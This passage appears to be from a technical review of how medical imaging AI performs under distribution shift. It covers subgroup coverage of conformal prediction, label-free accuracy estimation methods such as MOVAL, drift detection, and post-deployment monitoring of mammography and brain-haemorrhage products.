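Coverage can be uneven even without a change of site. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated on 500 photographs of skin lesions and measured coverage separately for seven kinds of lesion. With a single threshold, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six kinds, including melanoma. Moles were common and easy to classify, so their high coverage offset the missed melanomas in the overall figure.

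They also sorted the seven labels into benign and malignant, the distinction that decides treatment. As the target rose, most sets came to contain both benign and malignant labels, which doesn't help the doctor decide whether to operate.

Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis addresses the coverage problem, but coverage remains imprecise for small groups. Olsson and colleagues set separate thresholds for prostate cancer grades with a tolerated error of 20%, but the prediction sets omitted the correct grade for 18 of the 62 grade 2 cancers (29%). With only 80 calibration cases for that grade, chance could explain the excess over 20%.

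For patient groups, the most detailed evidence comes from forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. These forecasts predict future measurements rather than diagnose from images, but the calibration problem is the same. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses one visit to predict a patient's later test scores and markers of brain disease. Conformal prediction puts a band around each forecast, and a visit counts as covered if the bands contain all the measured values. The data came from two long-running studies, with 400 and 658 participants.

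The researchers chose the group expected to be at highest risk for each of eight characteristics, such as age, genetic risk and severity of dementia, and added men as the group for sex. They then compared one band for the whole population with separate bands for each group. Coverage was more than 1 percentage point too low in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. The abstract attributes all 57 to the population-wide band. In the detailed results, however, the population-wide band fell short in 44% of cases and the separate bands in 71%, so the 57 apparently include every combination where either failed.

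The population-wide band's coverage averaged 6.1 points below the target (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9) in groups with high genetic risk or severe disease. The average shortfall was zero across groups defined by age, sex, education or race, so an audit limited to demographic averages would have missed most of the problem. Some of these demographic groups still had shortfalls, such as about 5 points for people aged 80 or over.

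### What group-wise repairs achieve

Giving each group its own band is the standard remedy, but in this study it often made coverage worse. The table shows results from the 400-person study at a 95% target. "Repaired" is a method developed by Zhong, Wang and colleagues. The last column compares the width of its band with that of a population-wide band calibrated on the same pooled data.

| Group | Population-wide band | Separate bands | Repaired | Relative width |
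|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% | 1.6 |
| Severe dementia (CDR-SB above 4) | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% | 1.6 |
| Low cognitive score (MMSE below 24) | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% | 1.6 |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 94.5% | 76.4% | 94.5% | 1.5 |
| Aged 80 or over | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% | 1.2 |

The separate bands failed because many groups had fewer than the 19 calibration cases that a 95% target requires. The standard algorithm gives an infinitely wide band for such groups, but Zhong, Wang and colleagues used the highest score in the group instead. Coverage is then n/(n + 1) for a group of n cases, or 80% with four cases, and their measurements closely matched this formula. Olsson and colleagues' rule for dropping a label has the same effect, but the shortfall was tiny because each label had at least 366 cases.

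The population-wide band fails for another reason. It is too narrow for severely ill patients if their forecasts have very large errors more often than other patients' forecasts do. Collecting more data from everyone doesn't change that.

To fix this, the researchers kept the separate bands but found more calibration cases for them. They split the participants into ten parts and trained ten models, so that each participant had a score from a model not trained on them. Pooling these scores raised the typical group from about 17 calibration visits to about 78. The researchers also kept each group's band at least as wide as the population-wide one.

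With the repair, 91% of the high-risk groups reached their target, and the median band was 1.2 times as wide as the pooled population-wide band. Groups with severe disease needed wider bands. In the 658-person study, the band for severe dementia was 2.5 times as wide.

The repair could not help the smallest combinations of groups. People with severe dementia who also carried the APOE4 gene had only about 12 calibration visits even after pooling, and their coverage stayed at 91% against a target of 95%. Using the highest of 12 scores as the threshold gives an expected coverage of 12/13, or 92%, so 91% is about what the formula predicts. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the measured coverage suggests. For a target of 90%, the proof for pooled scores guarantees only about 80% coverage overall, and nothing for each group.

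In image classification, methods that correct uneven coverage between groups add labels to the prediction sets. When there are few possible diagnoses, the sets can end up including nearly all of them. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on microscope images of breast tissue with four possible diagnoses. It used the diagnoses as the groups because the dataset has no patient characteristics. With one threshold for all images, coverage for a diagnosis differed from the 90% target by an average of 15.7 percentage points, and sets contained an average of 2.9 labels. A method that equalises coverage between groups reduced the difference to 7.6 points but enlarged the sets to 3.4 labels. A stricter version produced sets averaging 3.9 of the four labels, which give almost no information about the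 diagnosis.

Their own method reached 6.2 points with sets of only 2.2 labels. It learns which images produce similar patterns of error and calibrates each image mainly on those, so it needs no fixed groups and no record of a patient's group. That could make it useful for hidden subgroups. However, it guarantees only overall coverage, and how close each group comes to the target depends on how well the method has learned the error patterns.

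How much equalising enlarges the prediction sets also depends on the data. On hospital records without images, the equalising method reduced the average difference from 27 points to 8, while sets grew only from 1.23 to 1.26 labels on average.

TRUECAM's developers also assessed fairness by comparing average set sizes between racial groups. At a target coverage of 90%, they report differences 27% to 42% smaller than with the original network, depending on the dataset. Groups with equal set sizes can still have unequal coverage, because when the model is confident but wrong, it produces a small set that can leave out the correct label.

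### Failed coverage as an alarm

A guarantee that fails on a new scanner can't protect patients there, but Olsson and colleagues proposed that hospitals use the failure to detect that something has changed. They compared results from new slides with those from the calibration set and calculated how many new slides it took to detect a difference. It took 49 for the new scanner alone, 10 for the Karolinska slides and 12 for the Stavanger slides.

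They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap must be about 41 percentage points to count as significant with 10 new cases, and about 20 points with 49. Detecting these shifts with so few cases is therefore a sign that they were very large. With 837 calibration cases, detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 240 new cases, and a gap much below 5 points would usually go unnoticed however many new cases there were. A rise in a system's error rate from 0.1% to 2% would mean 20 times as many mistakes, but would alone produce a gap of only about 2 points.

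The article's main text doesn't make clear whether the new cases need a confirmed diagnosis. It describes the test as comparing the distribution of "the predictions". If these are p-values for the true label, all 49 slides need a diagnosis. If they are the system's outputs, no diagnoses are needed, but a different mix of patients could also set off the alarm. In the Stavanger set, 71% of biopsies were benign, compared with 56% in the calibration set.

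One result suggests that the test used diagnoses. Only 20% of the 449 rescanned slides were benign, yet the test found no significant difference when the scanner was the same as in training. A comparison of outputs alone would probably have shown a difference with so many extra cancers, unless the calibration set for that experiment had a similar mix. A hospital that wants to copy the alarm should therefore plan for 49 diagnosed slides. This is manageable in pathology, because pathologists can read the first slides from a new scanner as usual while the AI runs in the background. It takes longer in screening, because 49 mammograms will usually contain no cancer.

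An alarm that needs no diagnoses is faster, but it detects changes in the images rather than errors. The alarm in the retinal study uses only the photographs, and it reliably flagged sites whose images differed from the calibration data. The study had only three databases, so it could hardly test how often a new camera would set off the alarm without causing more errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested an alarm for individual patients by mixing lung-cancer slides with an equal number of slides from patients with cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, eye or uterus. Coverage fell from the target of 95% to 47.8%. A fall to about half was inevitable, because neither of the two lung-cancer labels can be right for a tumour from another organ. The result therefore reflects the proportion of slides from other organs and doesn't show how much the model's accuracy on lung cancer had suffered.

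TRUECAM's detector separated lung-cancer slides from slides of other organs well, with an AUC of 0.949 for the older type of network. But at the setting that caught 99% of the slides from other organs, it also rejected 39% of the valid lung-cancer patients. A less strict setting rejects fewer patients but lets through more slides from other organs. TRUECAM compensates by giving more patients both labels, which kept coverage close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures. This protection leaves pathologists with more slides to read. Zhang and colleagues set the detector's threshold using known examples from other organs, and they warn that unexpected kinds of slide could still get past it.

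## Estimating accuracy at a new site without labelled cases

The alarms tested so far either need diagnosed cases or detect only that the images have changed. A hospital would rather know how accurate the model is on its own patients. Several methods estimate this from the model's confidence on a large batch of local cases without confirmed diagnoses. The confidence scores only have to predict the total number of errors, whereas deferral requires them to identify which cases are likely to be wrong.

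### From confidence to accuracy

The methods compare unlabelled cases from the new site with labelled cases from the source site, the hospital or scanner where developers validated the model. The simplest method uses the new cases alone:

estimated accuracy = average top class score at the new site.

A model's average confidence on unlabelled cases is a good estimate of its accuracy at a new site if the model is well calibrated there, which is rarely true after a scanner change. For the blood-cell classifiers that Sharma and Tapadiva tested on other laboratories' images, this estimate would have been roughly 35 percentage points too high.

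Difference of confidences corrects for the miscalibration already present at the source site:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average confidence at source − average confidence at new site).

If a model's accuracy is 90% at the source site and its average confidence falls from 95% there to 88% at the new site, its estimated accuracy at the new site is 83%. The formula assumes that accuracy falls by one percentage point for each point of lost confidence.

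Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a third method, thresholded confidence. It first finds the threshold t for which

share of source cases with confidence below t = source error rate,

and then applies the same threshold to the new cases:

estimated accuracy = share of new cases with confidence above t.

If source accuracy is 90%, the threshold is set so that 10% of source cases fall below it. If 25% of cases from the new scanner then fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy there is 75%.

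The cases below the threshold are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. If the model makes 100 errors on 1,000 source cases, the 100 cases below the threshold might include only 45 of those errors. The estimated number of errors is still right, because the 55 correct answers below the threshold offset the 55 errors above it. A new scanner can upset this balance. If 250 of 1,000 new cases fall below the threshold and 100 of those are correct, the estimate of 75% accuracy is right only if exactly 100 errors lie above it. If 180 errors lie above it, true accuracy is 67%. Adding unlabelled cases would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

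On benchmarks of images and text, Garg and colleagues found this method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reports mixed results from an early medical test. The researchers trained a network to rate breast density on mammograms from one type of scanner and tested it on three other types. They also took a network trained on images from 33 institutions and tested it at an institution outside that group. The table shows how far the estimates from thresholded confidence were from the true accuracy, with and without temperature scaling (dividing the raw scores by a constant).

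| Test images | Fall in true accuracy (points) | Error of estimate, unscaled | Error of estimate, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | 12 | 27 | 5 |
| Scanner 3 | 2 | 23 | 3 |
| Scanner 4 | 19 | 32 | 6 |
| Outside institution | 15 | 36 | 10 |

With scaling, the estimates were good enough to show a large fall in accuracy, but on scanner 3 the estimation error was bigger than the fall. Scaling also requires the raw scores, which Lu and colleagues expect most commercial products not to provide.

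Scaling may not explain all of the improvement. When a model has only two possible answers, dividing the raw scores by a constant doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, so it shouldn't affect thresholded confidence. Yet in a two-answer test on lymph-node slides, the error fell from 13 points to 8. This may be because computers round unscaled confidences to the same value when they are very close to 1.

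### When the disease is rare

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects a rare disease. If 1% of patients are ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Hospitals need estimates of sensitivity, specificity and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), and a good estimate of accuracy doesn't guarantee good estimates of these.

Networks trained mostly on healthy cases tend to be too confident when they predict "healthy" and not confident enough when they predict disease. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at the source site:

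| Prediction | Cases | Average confidence | Correct by confidence | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 950 | 99% | 940.5 | 931 |
| Ill | 50 | 71% | 35.5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 97.6% | 976 | 976 |

Overall confidence matches overall accuracy exactly, so calibrating all predictions together would change nothing. But estimates based on the confidences give about 10 missed patients and a sensitivity of 79%, while the true figures are 19 and 70%.

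Class-wise calibration corrects each kind of prediction separately. Here it would lower the confidence of "healthy" predictions by 1 point and raise that of "ill" predictions by 19. The corrected confidences then provide all four counts of the confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong answers for ill and healthy patients:

- true positives = positive predictions × estimated precision
- false positives = the remaining positive predictions
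- true negatives = negative predictions × estimated share of them that are correct
- false negatives = the remaining negative predictions

Sensitivity is then true positives / (true positives + false negatives), and the other measures follow in the same way.

In screening, a calibration error of 0.1 percentage points can change the sensitivity calculated this way by 10 points. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 women, 60 of them correctly. If 99.9% of the 9,000 negative predictions are right, the model missed 9 cancers and its sensitivity is 87%. If 99.8% are right, it missed 18 and its sensitivity is 77%.

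### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, developed confusion-matrix versions of the difference and threshold methods. They tested these versions on three public chest X-ray collections, two American and one Spanish. For each collection they trained three models, which detected fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They estimated each model's performance on its own collection and on the other two.

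The difference and threshold methods worked well on a model's own collection, with average errors below half a percentage point for accuracy, 2 to 4 points for sensitivity and below 1 point for precision. The next table gives the average errors, in percentage points, on the other two collections.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 47.6 |
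| Difference of confidences | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.2 |
| Difference, confusion matrix | 3.6 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.4 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 |
| Threshold, confusion matrix | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 14.8 |

The confusion-matrix version of thresholded confidence had the smallest error on all four measures. Flühmann and colleagues conclude that such estimates are reliable, but the sensitivity estimates are less reliable than that suggests. With an average error of 10 points, a model with an estimated sensitivity of 85% could easily find only 75% of ill patients. The confusion-matrix version of the difference method estimated sensitivity even less accurately than the version without a confusion matrix.

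The team also simulated two kinds of shift to see when the estimates fail. In the first, they added two white vertical bars to some images. In 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had fluid around the lung and absent if not, so the model could learn to use them as a shortcut, much as the pneumothorax model used chest drains. The team then made test sets with a growing share of images in which the bars did not match the diagnosis. The model's performance fell. The estimates also fell, but not enough, and were too optimistic specifically about the patients for whom the shortcut failed.

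The second simulation changed only how common the disease was, from 38% of patients to values between 5% and 95%. Every method failed on at least some measures. As in the earlier example of two clinics, a smaller share of a model's positive predictions are correct where the disease is rarer. But an image gets the same score however common the disease is, so a calibration learned at 38% prevalence overestimates the chance of disease for every flagged image at 5%. The confusion-matrix versions tracked changes in accuracy and precision better than the simpler versions, though still with large errors. The simpler versions were better at estimating sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on prevalence.

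### MOVAL

The most extensive test so far is of MOVAL, a free software tool that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. MOVAL calibrates separately for each class and performance measure. It can use several confidence scores, including the top class score and entropy, and its recommended version averages the results of three estimation methods.

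MOVAL also estimates the Dice coefficient of an outline. The true outline is unknown, so the formula uses the calibrated probabilities in its place:

estimated Dice = 2 × (sum of probabilities inside the outline) / (number of voxels in the outline + sum of probabilities over the whole scan).

Li and colleagues report results for six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Compared with the best earlier methods, MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by over 50% in segmentation.

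The evidence is narrower than the number of settings makes it appear. Two of the six tasks use everyday photographs. Each of the 449 shifted test sets counts as five settings because the researchers estimated five measures on it, and the remaining settings are reruns with other training methods or less calibration data. Only 28 of the 449 test sets come from real hospitals or scanners, while the others consist of artificially altered images.

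The results for outlines on MRI scans show why this matters. Errors are in points on a Dice scale from 0 to 100.

| Outlined structure | Error on altered images | Error on real new sites or scanners | Number of real test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4.3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Prostate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Stroke damage in the brain | 2.1 | 25.5 | 12 |

MOVAL was accurate enough to be useful for the heart and prostate. For stroke damage on real scanners, its estimated Dice was wrong by an average of 25 points, even though it did very well on altered versions of scans from the original machine. The best earlier method was wrong by 40 points, and a hospital couldn't base a decision on either. The published 52% reduction in error for three-dimensional scans is based on averages over the prostate and brain results, which hide the large error for stroke damage.

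The Dice formula suggests one possible cause. Suppose a network outlines 100 voxels, each with a probability of 0.9, and gives the rest of the scan probabilities near zero. The estimated Dice is 2 × 90 / (100 + 90), or 0.95. If the brain contains a second damaged area of 100 voxels that the network missed completely, the true Dice is about 2 × 90 / (100 + 190), or 0.62, but the estimate is still 0.95 because nothing in the network's output shows that the second area exists.

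The real-world classification task was to sort skin lesions into seven types. The developers used one collection for training and calibration and seven others for testing. The average error in the accuracy estimates fell from 6.9 to 3.9 points, which is apparently the source of the 43%. But estimates of sensitivity, averaged over the lesion types, were off by 23.0 points, hardly better than the best earlier method, which was off by 23.6. Ordinary moles made up between 34% and 99% of the lesions in the test collections, so accuracy often depended mostly on them. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy estimate wouldn't know how many melanomas the model was missing.

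Li and colleagues intend MOVAL for acquisition shift, where patients and patterns of disease are similar and the labelling rules are the same. They describe it as fairly robust to changes in how common each class is. However, when the photographs came from only the two rarest of ten classes, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 22 points with class-wise calibration and 27 without it. They recommend a manual review if the estimated accuracy is below the hospital's minimum, if different confidence scores give very different estimates, or if the estimated mix of diagnoses is unlike that at the source site.

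The calibration needs few labelled cases from the source site. About 60 per class gave stable estimates for classification, and six scans were enough for three-dimensional outlines. A lack of source data is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

### Two hospitals with the same images

Better calibration cannot make these methods work for every shift. Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the model, accuracy at a new site can be calculated only if the available data and the assumed kind of shift determine how images there relate to diagnoses. Two hospitals can have the same images but different true labels, as with the hazy images in the discussion of conformal prediction, and any method that uses only the images and the model's outputs gives both hospitals the same estimate.

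For example, take a model that calls an X-ray positive whenever it contains a certain shadow. At the source site, half the patients are ill. The shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the model is 80% accurate. At a new site, only 36% of images contain the shadow. This could have happened in at least two ways:

| | Fewer people are ill | Fewer images have the shadow |
|---|---|---|
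| What stays the same | How often ill and healthy patients have the shadow | How often people with and without the shadow are ill |
| Share of patients who are ill | 10% | 35% |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 25% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 83% |

The first column shows a prevalence shift and the second shows a covariate shift. An accuracy estimate of 72% is correct for one hospital and 11 points too low for the other.

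Without labelled cases, researchers can estimate accuracy at a new site only if they assume some limit on how hospitals differ. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) lists the two assumptions in the table and a third, called sparse joint shift, in which the diagnosis and a few features may change together while all other features keep their usual relation to them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that studies have mostly examined one source of change at a time. It tries to handle changes in population and data quality together, as when a hospital replaces its scanner while its patients are getting older.

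### Bringing in other models

A second model can provide information that the first one lacks. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes combining the predictions of the model under test with those of a general foundation model, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. The method treats the combined predictions as the missing labels and estimates accuracy from how closely the tested model agrees with them. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were consistently more accurate than those from methods that use only the tested model's outputs. The method depends on the two models making different mistakes, but Choi and colleagues found that different pretrained networks often failed on the same scans.

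A hospital may only need to know which of several models is best. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked six models for detecting pneumonia on Spanish chest X-rays without using the labels of those X-rays in the ranking. For each model, they sorted the Spanish images into groups by predicted probability. They then trained two small classifiers per group, one treating every image in the group as healthy and the other treating them all as pneumonia, with labelled source images supplying the opposite class. If only one of the two works well on held-out source images, the group is probably mostly one class, which means the model separated the patients well.

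For models with a small classifier trained on source labels, the ranking always matched the true one except for a single swap between neighbouring models. Ranking the models by their AUC at the source site did about as well when there were thousands of labelled source cases. The new method had a clearer advantage when labelled source cases were few. With 100 labelled American cases from the NIH, its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for ranking by source AUC.

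Larrea and colleagues also selected the Spanish images so that pneumonia was as common as at the source site, which removed any prevalence shift from the test. And a ranking can't show whether the best of the six models is good enough to use.

### Detecting that the data have changed

Drift detection addresses a simpler problem than any of these methods. It tests whether the new cases come from the same distribution as a reference set, but doesn't estimate accuracy.

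One kind of test compares model outputs. For each possible label, software compares the probabilities in the new batch with those in the reference set, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that Olsson and colleagues used for their alarm. The other kind compares the images themselves, using embeddings from a pretrained network. It measures how similar the embeddings are within and between the two batches:

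discrepancy = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches.

If both batches come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To decide whether a result is unusually high, the software repeatedly shuffles the images between the batches and recalculates the result.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the two tests detect different kinds of shift. Comparing outputs was much better at detecting prevalence shift, as one would expect, because more ill patients means more high scores. Comparing image features was better at detecting scanner changes. In the mammography test described earlier, comparing outputs detected only 25% of these changes. For chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among patients.

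A model's outputs can fail to reveal a new scanner because they contain only what the model computed for its own task. The mammography model rated breast density, and a new scanner can change the noise and contrast of images without changing the overall distribution of ratings. Accuracy may be unaffected, or it may fall because the model now rates some breasts too high and as many others too low.

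A detected change does not always mean a loss of accuracy. In the Stockholm experiment with rescanned slides, the scanner clearly altered the embeddings but had little effect on AUC. A large enough batch also makes even a trivial difference statistically significant.

The advantage of image features may also depend on the type of image and the network that computes them. Roschewitz and colleagues note that in an earlier comparison on retinal photographs, the feature-based test was less accurate than comparing outputs. In their own experiments, networks trained without labels on the same type of image were good at finding subtle changes. A network with random weights detected fewer of the mammography scanner changes than the trained networks.

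They therefore run both tests and then try to identify the cause of a change. Their software estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resamples the reference set to match it. If the image features no longer differ, it attributes the change to prevalence. If they still differ, something about the images has changed, and the software compares the outputs again to check whether prevalence also changed.

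This helps a hospital choose between correcting for prevalence and investigating the scanner, and Flühmann and colleagues recommend such checks alongside accuracy estimates. But the method could not distinguish the two hospitals with 36% shadows. A prevalence of 10% explains the images at both, so the software would report a prevalence shift at both, although 35% of patients at the second are ill. Real images contain more clues than one shadow, so the method will often do better than this, but there are no diagnoses to confirm those clues.

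### Checking an estimate with labelled cases

Li and colleagues suggest confirming doubtful estimates with a small labelled sample from the new site but don't say how small. The sample size needed depends on how large an error the hospital needs to detect.

Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90%. A radiologist checks 30 randomly chosen local cases, and the hospital rejects the estimate if the model got 7 or more wrong. The binomial distribution gives the chance of rejecting it:

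| True accuracy | Chance of 7 or more errors in 30 cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 85% | 15% |
| 75% | 65% |
| 65% | 94% |

Thirty cases are therefore enough to reveal an error of 25 points, but usually too few to detect one of 5 points. Measuring an accuracy of about 75% to within 5 points takes roughly 290 labelled cases, by the same formula as in ordinary validation. With that many, the hospital has measured accuracy directly and hardly needs the estimate. Unlabelled cases can still reduce the number of labelled cases needed. The method of Gao and Gronsbell roughly halved the variance of subgroup estimates, and if it worked as well here, about 145 labelled cases would be enough.

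The 30 cases have to be a random sample of everything the model reads. If radiologists check only the cases the model defers, the sample will contain too many difficult images and none of the model's confident errors.

For a rare disease, a random sample is also inefficient, and it helps to check positive and negative predictions separately. Precision is easy to check in screening because the women the model flags can have further tests, and 30 of them might be available within days. Missed cancers are much harder to check. It takes roughly 10,000 negative cases with a confirmed outcome to distinguish a miss rate of 0.1% among negative predictions from one of 0.2%. In the earlier example, those rates correspond to sensitivities of 87% and 77%. Even a rough check of sensitivity on 30 cancers requires about 4,300 examinations at 7 cancers per 1,000 women.

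## Evidence and rules from hospital use

Google's mammography system did well in a large validation but needed a new decision threshold once it ran on live data. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly and colleagues first tested it on stored mammograms of 115,973 women, most of them screened by five NHS services in 2015 and 2016. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers found over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers found up to three years after screening. The system's specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the reader.

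### Two weeks of live data

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the researchers connected the system to 12 London screening sites, run by two of the same five services. It read 9,266 examinations without affecting anyone's care. After about two weeks, the researchers compared its recall rate with the first human reader's and set a new threshold for each service.

| Service | AI, first threshold | Human, same period | AI, new threshold | Human, same period |
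|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was an AI recall rate at most 2 percentage points above the human rate. The new threshold barely met this target at service 1, and at service 2 the gap was still more than 5 points.

The AI had read 3,678 examinations by the time the thresholds changed. A few hundred would have been enough to reveal a gap this large. Recall rates can also be measured without diagnoses, which is why the team used them. Accuracy was harder to check because the whole live phase included only 73 cancers.

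Kelly and colleagues had set the first thresholds on images from 2016. By 2023, they report, the services had newer Hologic machines, the human readers recalled fewer healthy women, and the mix of cases was different. The study can't separate the effects of these three changes. The system's AUC, measured per breast, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it still ranked the mammograms well and only the threshold had failed. Mia failed in the same way in Scotland.

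In the validation data, the AI had already recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. The newer machine supplied only 4% of the examinations, so it barely affected the overall result. Mia's vendor had also calibrated its product on the Lorad Selenia and had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. Both products recalled too many women on the Selenia Dimensions, which made up a quarter of the machines in the British audit of mammography settings.

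Each service's recall rate, a single number, was enough to show that something was wrong. Uncertainty scores were not used to find or correct the shift. Such a score might not have helped much, because its threshold would presumably have been set using the same 2016 images.

It could not show whether the system worked equally well for all women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing this requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup. At the rate these two services detect cancers, it would take about three and a half years to find 150 in a group that makes up 10% of women.

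### Software upgrades

The jump in Mia's recall rate after a scanner upgrade was found in a similar way. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries and colleagues plotted each mammography unit's recall rate over time and saw that it rose abruptly on a different date for each unit. They then read the image headers and found that the dates matched the software updates.

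The vendor responded by setting a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. It had received 16,204 labelled examinations to set a local threshold, but so few of the cancers had been imaged with the new software that the researchers had to supply 35 more. With the two thresholds, Mia found 91.4% of the screen-detected cancers in the test data and recalled 13.0% of women. British standards allow a recall rate of up to 9% for the whole screening process, so human readers still had to filter Mia's recalls.

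This all happened on stored images, but *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, describes it as an event in a working clinic, where the upgrade made the AI flag nearly 50% of examinations. That figure came from applying the vendor's original threshold to images from before and after the upgrade.

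Updating the AI itself can have similar effects. The Royal College of Radiologists also describes a hospital that updated its program for measuring lung nodules on CT and ran both versions on the same scans. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison didn't require diagnoses, but it couldn't show which version was right.

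AI can also perform well in large-scale live use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, an observational study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). But radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. The rates are also averages across all sites, which could hide a problem at one of them.

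### Running other models beside a commercial product

Most hospitals can't do what the London and Scottish researchers did. In *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) write that most buyers of commercial AI can't independently measure its performance and have to rely on the vendor. They built a prototype that continuously measures how well a product detects brain haemorrhages on CT.

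Many uncertainty scores also need access to the product's internal workings, which vendors rarely give. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* by training five separate models for the same task. Each model classifies the scan as "bleed" or "no bleed", and the uncertainty score is the number of models whose result differs from the product's. AuntMinnie's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports that the physician sees a red, yellow or green signal in the hospital version.

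The researchers tested this on 2,919 stored CT scans, using an FDA-cleared product.

| Product's answer | All five models agree | At least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Wrong | 138 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one model disagreed and on 9% of the others. Reviewing every scan with a disagreement would catch 77% of the errors but would mean reviewing 45% of all scans. The remaining 138 errors were silent failures, with no disagreement to flag them. Most involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble a bleed. In 117 of them, the product and all five models classified the scan as negative.

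The researchers therefore chose stricter rules for a warning. A positive answer gets one if at least three of the five models disagree, and a negative answer only if all five do. They then calculated the effect at different rates of disease, assuming that a radiologist would correct every flagged error. Their figures imply the following for 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a bleed:

| Product's answer | Errors without the monitor | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
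|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 36 | 11 | 1 or 2 |
| No bleed | 20 | 4 | 14 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings on negative answers are not worthwhile at this prevalence, because the false alarms outweigh the gain in accuracy. This conclusion gives a missed bleed the same weight as an unnecessary second look, but a hospital might well accept 18 extra looks to find 4 missed bleeds. The larger problem is that 16 of the 20 missed bleeds get no warning.

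The monitor also needs labelled data. The five models learned from up to 18,370 scans, though the benefit of adding more levelled off at around 10,000. A hospital would have to repeat this training for each product it wants to monitor, and a new scanner could cause errors in the monitor as well as the product. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race.

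### What clinicians do with a warning

A warning only helps if the reader responds to it sensibly. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang and colleagues cite evidence that physicians are more likely to use an AI's answer when it comes with a clear statement of confidence. This helps when the confidence is justified, but it makes silent failures more dangerous. The editorial *Artificial intelligence and radiographer preliminary image evaluation* cites a British study in which radiographers said they would be more certain if an AI agreed with them and would seek a second opinion if it disagreed. They may act differently in a busy clinic.

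Some clinicians want AI software to show how certain it is. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software never indicates when it is uncertain. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* named a heatmap and a confidence level as the most essential things to display with a chest X-ray finding. One cared mainly about the heatmap and only a little about the confidence level. That preference is unfortunate, because Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps added almost nothing to confidence scores for catching errors.

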